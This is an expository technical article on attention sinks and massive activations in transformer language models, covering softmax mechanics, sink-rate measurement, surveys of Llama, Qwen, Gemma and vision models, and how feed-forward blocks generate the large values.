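# Attention sinks and massive activations in transformer language models

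## What attention sinks and massive activations are

Attention sinks and massive activations are two patterns inside transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. An attention sink is a token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark in the model's input) that receives a large share of the model's attention regardless of its meaning. It is usually the first token. A massive activation is a single number in the model's internal state that is about a thousand or more times larger than a typical one. The two tend to occur at the same tokens.

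The attention pattern is older than its name. Researchers described it in 2019 as "null attention" or a "no-op", and Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, introduced the present term. A year later Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, named the second pattern. The literature has grown quickly since then: Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, reviewed more than 200 studies. Neither pattern is a marginal oddity. On a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, almost 80% of the attention goes to the first token, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

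### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs, for each position, a probability for every token that could come next. It first looks up a vector for each token, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is several thousand in a large model. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds therefore stays there until a later layer adds its negative.

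Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately: it expands the token's vector to three or four times its size, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, both kinds of block update the stream in the same way:

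$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $H_i$ holds the residual streams of all tokens before block $i$, and $F_i$ is the function that block computes. RMSNorm rescales each token's vector to the fixed length $\sqrt{d}$ without changing its direction. (In practice, a learned scale for each dimension follows, which can be folded into the next weight matrix.) Most current models are pre-norm, meaning they normalize the copy of the vector that enters a block but not the residual stream itself. This design does not limit how large a number in the stream can grow. However, *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) points out that attention in such a model depends mainly on the direction of a token's vector, not its raw size.

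The attention block consists of many attention heads working in parallel, each of which adds its own contribution to the stream. For every token, a head multiplies the normalized vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score $s_{ij}$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

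$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,v_j$$

A final learned matrix maps $o_i$ back to the size of the residual stream. The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the next token from its input instead of predicting it.

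Queries and keys determine which tokens a head takes information from, while values determine what information it takes. The two computations are separate, and a token's value in a given head is the same no matter which later token attends to it.

### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

The softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so the attention weights for each token are positive and add up to one, however badly the keys match the query. A head therefore cannot attend to nothing by giving every token a low score. Only differences between scores affect the weights, because adding the same constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. A head whose scores are all −50 gives each token an equal weight, just as it would if the scores were all 0.

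This is a problem for many heads because they are useful only occasionally. The best-known example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small two-layer models. If the current token has occurred before in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next. Often there is no earlier occurrence. If the head then weighted all visible tokens equally, it would add the average of their values to the residual stream, which would be unrelated to its task. In the models Elhage and colleagues studied, the head instead attends to the first token and does nothing.

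Xiao and colleagues argue that attention sinks form because surplus attention has to go somewhere. They attribute the sink's position at the start of the text to the causal mask. Every later token can attend to the first token, whereas a token in the middle is available only to those after it, so training can more easily turn the first one into a sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) add that the first token can attend only to itself, so nothing else in the text influences its vector. Many models put a special BOS ("beginning of sequence") token first, which makes that vector the same for every input. An ordinary word in first position can also serve as a sink.

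How large a score does a sink need? Take a token that can attend to 1,000 tokens, itself included. Let the first token have a score of 9.1 and the other 999 a score of 0. Since $e^{9.1}$ is about 8,955 and $e^0$ is 1, the first token's weight is

$$\frac{8955}{8955+999} \approx 0.90.$$

If the text grows to 100,000 tokens and the scores stay the same, the denominator rises to about 109,000 and the first token's share drops to 8%. The first token's score would have to rise to about 13.7 to bring its share back to 90%.

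Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved the general version in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the gap between a head's highest and lowest score never exceeds $\delta$, then each of the $n$ tokens gets a weight between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$, so all the weights shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. They also measured the gap in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one, with maxima of 14.8 and 32.7. The example's gap of 9.1 is higher than average but well within the range of real heads. At a gap of 5.8, a single token among 4,000 can get at most about 8% of the attention, so a strong sink in a text of that length requires a head with an unusually wide gap.

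### What a sink does to a head's output

The sink token's value vector is usually tiny, so a head can put 90% of its attention on that token and still add little to the residual stream. If the vector were of ordinary size, the head would write the first token's value into the stream at every position. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call this a "value-state drain" and treat it as a regular feature of attention sinks. Gu and colleagues observed the same thing in Llama 3 8B, where the first token's keys are also small.

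In the 1,000-token example, suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1 and the first token's has length 0.01. The sink then contributes 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the output. The other 999 tokens share the remaining 10% of the attention. Their values would add 0.10 if they all pointed the same way, but only about 0.003 if their directions were unrelated, because they would mostly cancel. The output therefore has a length of roughly 0.01 if the directions are unrelated and 0.11 if they all align. If the same head put 90% of its attention on an ordinary token, the output would have a length of about 0.9. At 100,000 tokens, however, the sink holds only 8% of the attention, and the output is mostly an average of the other tokens' values.

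Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token. They compare the head to an if-else statement. In the example they plotted, the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. A value vector is the same for every token that attends to it, so the apostrophe's value cannot be large for the tokens that need it and small for the rest. The head can only attend elsewhere when the value is not needed, which is why a separate token such as BOS is useful.

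A sink head gives most of its attention to a sink token, and it is dormant on the inputs where it does so. Guo and colleagues instead call a head dormant at a token if it contributes very little to the residual stream there. The two definitions mostly agree when the sink's value vector is small, but a sink's contribution is not always close to zero. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues separated the part of the attention output that comes from sink tokens from the part that comes from all other tokens. The sink part was nearly identical at every position, so the head in effect adds a constant regardless of context. A no-op in this looser sense is a default state in which a head adds either almost nothing or only a constant. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax transformers need sinks for tasks in which a model should act only when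 a trigger appears.

### Measuring sinks

A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, too many to inspect one at a time. The usual summary is the sink rate, which Gu and colleagues introduced. For head $h$ in layer $l$, they average the attention that all $T$ positions of a text pay to the first token. They then count the share of heads for which the average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

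$$\alpha_1^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i,1}^{l,h}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_1^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\!\left(\alpha_1^{l,h} > \epsilon\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average is at least $1/T$ because the first token's attention weight on itself is always 1.

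Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3 but acknowledge there is no principled way to find the best value. They wanted a strict threshold that did not make the result too dependent on text length. Some dependence remains, so they compare models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. For example, suppose that in the head from the worked example, the first token scores 9.1 and all others score 0 at every position. The average attention to the first token is then over 99% for a text of 64 tokens, 95% for 1,000 tokens and 22% for 100,000. With a threshold of 0.3, the head counts as a sink head at the first two lengths but not at the third, although its scores have not changed.

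The sink rate is easy to confuse with the share of attention that goes to the sink. A head with an average of 0.31 on the first token counts as much as one with 0.99, so the sink rate can be 100% even when the first token receives less than a third of the attention. The two happen to be similar for Llama 3.1 405B, where Barbero and colleagues report about 80% for both.

The survey by Su and colleagues defines sinks by token instead of by head. A token is a sink if the total attention it receives is more than $\tau$ times the average over all tokens, with $\tau$ as high as 1,000 in one study. The attention weights from each token sum to one, so this average is always exactly 1. At $\tau = 1{,}000$, no text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can contain a sink, which rules out the 64-token samples behind many published sink rates. Papers that disagree about how common sinks are may therefore be using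 different definitions.

Both measures also ignore how much information a token carries. Su and colleagues argue that a token is a sink only if it gets a lot of attention despite carrying little information. A head that collected something useful from the first word of every text would still raise the sink rate. There is good evidence that heads don't usually do this. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, the model still attended heavily to those positions.

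### Massive activations

An activation here is the value in the residual stream for one token in one dimension after one layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues call it massive if its magnitude is above 100 and "at least or around" 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. They present this as a loose criterion. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) states it as two exact inequalities, $\max|h| > 100$ and $\max|h| \ge 1000\cdot\mathrm{median}|h|$, which can exclude a borderline value that the original wording allows.

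In Llama 2 7B, for example, the residual stream after a middle layer holds about 40,000 numbers for a short sentence, with a median magnitude of 0.2. At most four of them are massive, and the two largest have magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547. The massive values always occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

Massive activations resemble outlier features, which engineers who compress models already knew about. An outlier feature is a whole dimension of the residual stream that is large at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is one entry at one token. Massive activations are also considerably larger than the usual cut-off for an outlier feature, which is a magnitude of 6. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of them was a dimension with massive activations.

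In Llama 2 7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards the tokens that carry them are attention sinks, receiving most of the attention. The effect on attention must come from the vector's direction, because RMSNorm shrinks a value such as 2,622 before it reaches a head. This overlap doesn't show that a sink needs a massive activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues regard the large values as the cause of the concentrated attention, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the two patterns coincide largely because of the pre-norm design and can occur separately.

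### Explanation or nuisance

One reason to study attention sinks and massive activations is that sinks can make attention plots misleading. In the worked example, a plot of the head's attention would show the first token as by far the most important input, with 90% of the weight, even though it contributes only 0.009 to the output. Elhage and colleagues encountered this problem in 2021 and multiplied each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector before plotting it. If such corrections are enough, researchers can control for sinks and massive activations and otherwise ignore them.

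The other reason is that they may explain some of a model's behavior. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is dormant on some tokens and active on others, and if we know what switches it, we know a small part of how the model handles text. Sinks could also explain failures, if a model goes wrong on an input because a sink forms in the wrong place or does not form at all. Claiming that sinks explain behavior is stronger than claiming that they are common, or even that models break without them. It requires showing that an account of a model's sinks predicts something about its output that we could not have predicted otherwise.

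## Surveys of trained models: where the two phenomena appear

Researchers first came across attention sinks while studying grammar. In 2019 two groups plotted the attention of trained language models to see whether heads followed grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Some heads did, but a large share of the attention went to tokens with no grammatical role.

### From separator tokens to attention sinks

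*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied BERT, which Google had trained to fill in masked words. BERT has no causal mask, so a token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its input consists of two passages with a separator token after each. The team ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens through the model, which has 144 attention heads. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, the two separators would receive less than 2% of it. Heads in earlier layers often attended to a special token at the start of the input, and heads in the deepest layers often attended to full stops and commas.

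Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word. For example, one head in layer 8 attends from direct objects to their verbs, and it attends to the correct verb 87% of the time. For words that aren't nouns, it mostly attends to the separator. Clark and colleagues thought this explanation more likely than one in which the separator collects a summary of its passage for other heads to use. If it did, heads processing the separator should attend broadly over the passage, but they put more than 90% of that attention on the two separators.

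They tested this idea by measuring how much BERT's loss $\mathcal{L}$ (its prediction error) reacts to a small change in each attention weight. For the separators, the reaction becomes very small from layer 5 onwards, which is also where they start to attract a lot of attention. Since a head's output is $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, the quantity they measured is the size of

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j .$$

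It is small if token $j$'s value vector is short or points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. The result therefore fits the very short value vectors that later studies found at sink tokens. But it only concerns small changes, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a head could no longer attend to the separator.

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that does have a causal mask, showed the same pattern at the first token. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) ran 10,000 Wikipedia sentences through the smallest version of GPT-2. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, and in some heads over 97% did. Some attention to the first token is unavoidable in short texts, because early tokens have few others to attend to. In a sentence of 28 tokens, about the average length in this corpus, a head that spread its attention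 evenly would give the first token 14% on average. Vig and Belinkov called the pattern "null attention" and excluded it from the rest of their analysis as uninformative. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found a similar share, 52%, in the larger GPT-2 Medium, where the first token received the most attention in 76% of all pairs of a head and an attending token.

Research on unusually large activations began separately. *BERT Busters* (2021) identified a few outlier dimensions in the layer outputs of six BERT-type models. Disabling them changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters but badly damaged the models' performance. Such dimensions also existed in four other transformers, including GPT-2, but the damage from disabling them varied. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, Timkey and van Schijndel also found dimensions in GPT-2's second-to-last layer in 2021, with values up to 3,000.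 These few dimensions dominated several standard measures of similarity between internal representations.

In 2023 Xiao and colleagues showed that the attention pattern persists in much larger models. In their plots for Llama 2 7B, which Su and colleagues reproduce, attention in the first two layers goes mainly to nearby tokens, while in the deeper layers it concentrates on the first token across all heads.

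### The size and location of massive activations

To find where massive activations occur, Sun, Chen and colleagues ran 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each through a range of models and recorded the residual stream after every layer. The table shows three of their models, with magnitudes from a single layer of each.

| Model | Three largest magnitudes | Median | Dimensions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
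| Llama 2 7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token; first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264; 781; 51 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token; delimiters; some words, such as "and" and "of" |

In Llama 2 13B, the massive activations are clearly separated from the rest, with the second-largest value at 781 and the third at 51. The values in Llama 2 7B fall more gradually, from 802 to 477, 157 and 46, so how many count as massive depends on the threshold. The largest values in Llama 2 70B exceed 15,000.

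The values of massive activations also barely depend on the text. Across the 100 texts, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, about 6% of the mean. In Llama 2 13B, the standard deviation was about 1% of the mean. Ordinary activations have standard deviations larger than their means. Massive activations therefore can't carry much information about a particular text, although a model may still depend on them as constants.

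Massive activations stay nearly constant from layer to layer. In Llama 2 7B they appear in layer 2 and last until layer 30 of 32, and in the 13B model they appear in layer 4. A single layer produces them in both models, but in some others, such as Microsoft's Phi-2, they build up over many layers.

Sun, Chen and colleagues sort the models into three groups by the tokens that carry massive activations. In Llama 2 13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token does. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or line break does too. In the third group, which includes Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Falcon 40B and Phi-2, massive activations also occur at other delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own. In Llama 2 70B, they even occur at some numerals, such as those in dates. Size doesn't explain the grouping, since the three Llama 2 models are each in a different group and the mid-sized 13B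 model has massive activations in the fewest locations.

Fine-tuning a model for chat usually changes the values and locations of its massive activations very little. Mixtral is a partial exception because its massive activations no longer appear at line breaks after fine-tuning.

Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models store constants at delimiters and function words because overwriting these tokens loses little information. This is plausible for the models they examined but doesn't hold for every model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found massive activations at words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon 7B and two of Google's Gemma 3 models.

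### Massive activations and outlier features

Sun, Chen and colleagues found no massive activations in the outlier features of Llama 2. They took their definition of an outlier feature from research on model compression. A dimension qualifies if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 out of 100 texts.

The definition makes some separation inevitable, because two tokens with massive activations are only 0.05% of a 4,096-token text, far below the required 6%. A dimension with massive activations could still have qualified through its values at other tokens, but none did, so in Llama 2 these dimensions aren't large across the text as a whole.

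The distinction is less clear in the older work. GPT-2 has massive activations at the first token, so some of the large values that Timkey and van Schijndel attributed to whole dimensions may have come from that token alone. Outlier weights can also occur in the same dimension as massive activations. In Llama 2 13B, the learned scales that follow normalization have an outlier in dimension 2100, one of the two dimensions with massive activations.

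### How common attention sinks are

The most systematic figures come from Gu and colleagues, who measured the sink rate on three kinds of input: ordinary text, tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and a single token repeated many times. They also compared base models with their chat versions. The table gives the percentage of heads that put more than 30% of their attention on the first token.

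| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated | Chat version, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 | 88.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 | 98.9 |

All four models have high sink rates on random tokens, so a sink does not require meaningful text. Random tokens do change the rates somewhat, especially for Mistral 7B, whose rate drops by 22 percentage points. Gu and colleagues compared 17 kinds of text, including legal documents, computer code and emails, and found similar rates. Chat training also has little effect on the rates of the Llama models, which suggests that sinks form during pretraining.

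When the input is a single token repeated, the sink rate falls to zero in Mistral and Llama because all positions end up with the same residual stream, so the first no longer differs from the rest. GPT-2 XL keeps most of its sinks because it adds a different learned vector at each position. In both Mistral and Llama, every copy of the repeated token has massive activations, so a massive activation at the first token is not enough to make it a sink unless the token also differs from those around it.

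Sinks occur even in very small models, including Pythia 14M. Jamba, a hybrid with attention in only 4 of its 32 layers, has a sink rate of 88%. In most models, sinks are weaker in early layers than in later ones.

Gu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether larger models have more sinks. Their main text describes a clear increase with size only in the Pythia family, but their appendix describes one within model families generally. Barbero and colleagues found a strong increase in Llama 3.1, where 46% of heads are sink heads in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. They used 170 different prompts and a stricter threshold, counting only heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds 80%.

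The number of heads below the threshold also rises with model size, from about 550 of 1,024 in the smallest model to about 1,360 of 5,120 in the middle one and 3,500 of 16,128 in the largest. Barbero and colleagues take the rising share of strong sinks as support for their view that larger models need stronger protection against over-mixing, the repeated averaging that makes tokens too alike. But a model with 16,000 heads may simply have more that are rarely useful. We can't tell which explanation is right from three models that differ in depth, width and number of heads.

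The sink rate depends as much on the threshold as on the model. Llama 3 8B has a sink rate of 99% at a threshold of 0.3, while the closely related Llama 3.1 8B has 46% at 0.8. The prompts also differed, but the gap suggests that roughly half the heads in such a model give the first token between 30% and 80% of their attention. These heads may still collect a fair amount of information from other tokens, so the 99% figure does not mean that almost all heads are idle.

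A high sink rate also does not mean that a model is better. Meta's OPT models have stronger sinks than Pythia models of similar size, but Gu and colleagues found that the two families perform about equally well on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of a text.

### First position or special token

The first token of a text is often a BOS token, so the sink could depend on that token or on its position. To separate the two, Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary first in turn and checked whether it developed massive activations. They tested seven models from the Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family. The share of tokens that developed massive activations ranged from 98.4% in the Qwen 2.5 models to 99.9% in the Qwen 3 models. In Llama 2 7B, all but 113 of the 32,000 tokens did. Tokens that developed massive activations in first position rarely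 did so later in a text.

In these models, almost any token shows both phenomena when it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this to the first token being able to attend only to itself. The exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their starting vectors are still close to their random initial values, probably because training seldom updated them.

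In Gemma models, massive activations depend on the BOS token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* tested 18 models with and without it. Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models had massive activations only when the BOS token was present, so an ordinary word in first position does not produce them in these models. The three Gemma 3 models had massive activations in both cases, but much larger ones with the BOS token. The result of the vocabulary test therefore applies to Llama and Qwen and not to language models in general. A researcher who leaves out the BOS token may also see no massive activations in a model that has them in normal use.

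### Models that lack massive activations

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found massive activations in 17 of its 18 models when the input included a BOS token. The exception was OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its predecessor, OLMo 7B, had them, so they can disappear from one generation of a model family to the next. However, the definition requires a value at least 1,000 times the median, so a model without massive activations can still have some unusually large values.

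The other models also varied more than the first surveys suggested. In Llama 2 the massive activations stay at roughly the same size through the middle layers, but in Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma 3 models they keep growing. These Gemma models normalize the output of each block as well as its input, which may be related to this growth. In Gemma 3 some values exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number a common 16-bit format can represent, and the model then produced infinities. All the models with massive activations had only a few of them, in a few fixed dimensions.

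Some developers now try to prevent sinks, massive activations or both, and Su and colleagues list several recent examples. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, in which a learned factor can reduce a head's output to almost zero. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash give heads a learned bias that absorbs spare attention. Meituan's LongCat-Flash was trained with a penalty on large activations. Most of the prevalence figures above come from models without such measures, so the figures will become less representative if more developers adopt these methods. The figures also cover only models with public weights, because measuring a sink requires access to a model's internals.

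### Vision transformers and registers

Vision transformers divide an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a token. They have no causal mask, so every patch can attend to every other. Su and colleagues still report sinks in these models, mostly at patches of plain background near the edges of the image. As in language models, these patches have small value vectors. Together with the sinks at BERT's separator tokens, this suggests that sinks can form without a causal mask, though the mask helps determine where they form.

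Massive activations are less common among vision models than among language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used vision transformers. As in language models, they occur in fixed dimensions, but the patches where they occur vary from image to image. They appear only in the later layers. The small version of DINOv2 has none, and neither does the large version of MAE, a model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. One of MAE's dimensions has large values at every token, so it looks more like an outlier feature than a massive activation.

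In 2023 Darcet and colleagues added extra learned tokens, called registers, to the input of vision transformers. This made attention maps smoother and improved the models' performance. Darcet and colleagues proposed that registers collect information about the whole image, which the models had previously collected in background patches. This resembles the idea that BERT's separator token summarizes its passage.

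Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the proposal in versions of DINOv2 with four registers. In the largest model, all massive activations were in the third register, which also received most of the attention from the token used for classification. They then replaced every register's vector, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, which removed any information specific to one image. If a model needed that information to classify images, its accuracy should fall. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points in the three smaller ones.

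So for classification, the registers work as constants. The experiment doesn't show that a model can do without registers, since heads could still attend to the averages. It also doesn't rule out that registers hold image information that matters for other tasks, such as marking an object's outline.

### Why co-occurrence does not establish a cause

The best survey evidence that massive activations and attention sinks are related is that their positions change together from model to model. In Llama 2 13B, only the first token has massive activations, and attention concentrates on that token alone. In Llama 2 7B, attention also concentrates on the first full stop or line break, and in Llama 2 70B, on a numeral that has massive activations. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but massive activations could cause sinks, training could produce massive activations because heads need a sink,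 or another part of the design could cause both. In 2026, Sun, Canziani and colleagues still described earlier work as leaving the causal relationship unclear.

A larger survey would not necessarily help, because the models are not independent cases. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B have massive activations in the same dimension, 2070, and Sun, Chen and colleagues infer that Mixtral's training may have started from Mistral's weights. More importantly, most of the models share the pre-norm design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues largely attribute the overlap between sinks and massive activations to this design. When they trained variants with a different normalization, the sinks remained, but the largest activations shrank to a fraction of their usual size.

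## How trained weights produce a massive activation and a sink

Several groups have traced massive activations and sinks through the weights of trained models to find out whether the first lead to the second. In the fullest account, by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, an early feed-forward block adds a few very large values to the first token's residual stream. Normalization then makes this token's vector nearly the same in every text, so its key is nearly constant too. Heads whose queries match that key become sink heads.

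### Early blocks add the values and late blocks cancel them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the three largest values in the residual stream after each block, and each block's output separately. The values jump in one or two early blocks, stay level through the middle of the model and disappear near the end. They stay level because the stream keeps whatever a block adds to it, and the middle blocks add only about a hundredth to a thousandth as much to the same dimensions. They disappear when a late block adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The table gives the layers where this happens. Unlabeled entries are feed-forward blocks.

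| Model | Layers in total | Layers that add the values | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 (attention) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 (attention) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45, 46, 47, 48 (attention) |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 (attention) |

In all six models, feed-forward blocks add the massive activations. Attention blocks often help cancel them, and in Qwen3 14B an attention block does so alone. A canceling block receives only the normalized vector, which doesn't directly give the size of the raw values. A nearly fixed correction can still work because massive activations have nearly the same values in every text.

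Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, identified the same two layers in Llama 2 7B by a different method. They approximated each layer by a matrix $L = I + R$, where $I$ passes the residual stream on unchanged and $R$ is what the layer adds. If a layer removes a vector $x$, then $Lx \approx 0$ and $Rx \approx -x$, so $x$ is an eigenvector of $R$ with a negative eigenvalue. Layer 31 has such an eigenvector, and it points in nearly the same direction as the hidden states of tokens with massive activations. The direction in which layer 2 can produce its largest output is also within about 6 degrees of these hidden states. The hidden states hardly differ in direction from one another, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between pairs across 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

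### How a feed-forward block squares its input

Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use a type of feed-forward block known as SwiGLU. It has three weight matrices:

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is a token's normalized vector, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of this product is the output of one neuron, and Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons per block. Neuron $i$ takes the dot products of $h$ with row $g_i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and row $u_i$ of $W_{\text{up}}$, applies SiLU to the first, and multiplies the result by the second. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative numbers to nearly zero.

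Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through Llama 2 7B. For tokens with massive activations, SiLU barely changed the length or direction of $W_{\text{gate}}h$ in the blocks that add and cancel the large values. They therefore drop SiLU for these tokens, which leaves a product of two dot products for each neuron. Output dimension $k$ is then a quadratic function of the input:

$$y_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(g_i^\top h)(u_i^\top h) = h^\top U_k h, \qquad U_k=\sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

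Since $h^\top U_k h$ is a single number, it doesn't change if we replace $U_k$ by its transpose, or by the average of the two, $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$. This matrix is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_r$ of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_r$, and $h^\top S_k h = \sum_r \lambda_r (s_r^\top h)^2$. In the dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ is far larger than the rest, and only its term matters. RMSNorm gives $h$ the length $\sqrt d$, so if $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and the eigenvector $s_\star$, then $s_\star^\top h = \sqrt d\cos\theta$ and

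$$y_k \approx \lambda_\star (s_\star^\top h)^2 = \lambda_\star\, d\cos^2\theta .$$

The last line of the derivation in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* instead reads $\lambda_\star\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which leaves out the square. With the square, the output for a vector in a random direction is about $\lambda_\star$, because $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$. For a vector exactly along $s_\star$, the output is $d\lambda_\star$, which is 4,096 times as large in Llama 2 7B. The misprinted formula would make it only about 64 times as large.

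In Llama 2 7B, the matrices $U_k$ are exceptionally large only for the dimensions with massive activations, and only in the blocks that add or cancel them. The matrices for these dimensions also share nearly the same eigenvector $s_\star$, which we call the trigger direction. A token that points in this direction gets large values in all of these dimensions, in proportions set by the eigenvalues. Few tokens have massive activations because most hardly point in this direction.

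In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined six models and found that the assumption that SiLU changes nothing approximately holds in only one. They instead attribute massive activations to a single dimension of the block's input, which is dimension 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. When they gave this model five random tokens, the first token had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 and a magnitude below 2 in every other dimension. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in dimension 894.

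They then fed random vectors directly into the block. The output had massive activations when they moved a vector's largest value into dimension 894, but not when they moved it into dimension 0 or 1742.

Mao and colleagues also proved that as the value $x$ in one input dimension grows, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. By this rule, the first token's value of 8.8 has about 73 times the effect of the next-highest value, 1.03. The proof allows for SiLU suppressing some neurons. When $x$ is large and positive, SiLU leaves neurons with a positive gate weight for this dimension nearly unchanged and pushes those with a negative one toward zero.

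The objection therefore does not refute the quadratic growth, but the formula with $\cos^2\theta$ needs a restriction. It gives the same output for $h$ and $-h$, whereas Mao and colleagues find that the input value must be positive in some models and negative in others.

### Super weights and massive weights

In Llama 3.2 1B, the fixed vector is almost exactly one column of $W_{\text{down}}$, so a single neuron produces nearly the entire effect. That would explain several properties of massive activations together. If only neuron $i$ matters and its output is $a_i$, then for every dimension $k$

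$$y_k \approx W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,a_i .$$

The massive activations then appear in the dimensions where column $i$ has its largest entries, regardless of the text. They all scale with $a_i$, so they rise together and in the same ratios as those entries. They also share a trigger direction because $a_i$ depends on the input only through the rows $g_i$ and $u_i$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these rows are nearly parallel for the relevant neurons, which makes $a_i$ roughly proportional to the square of one dot product.

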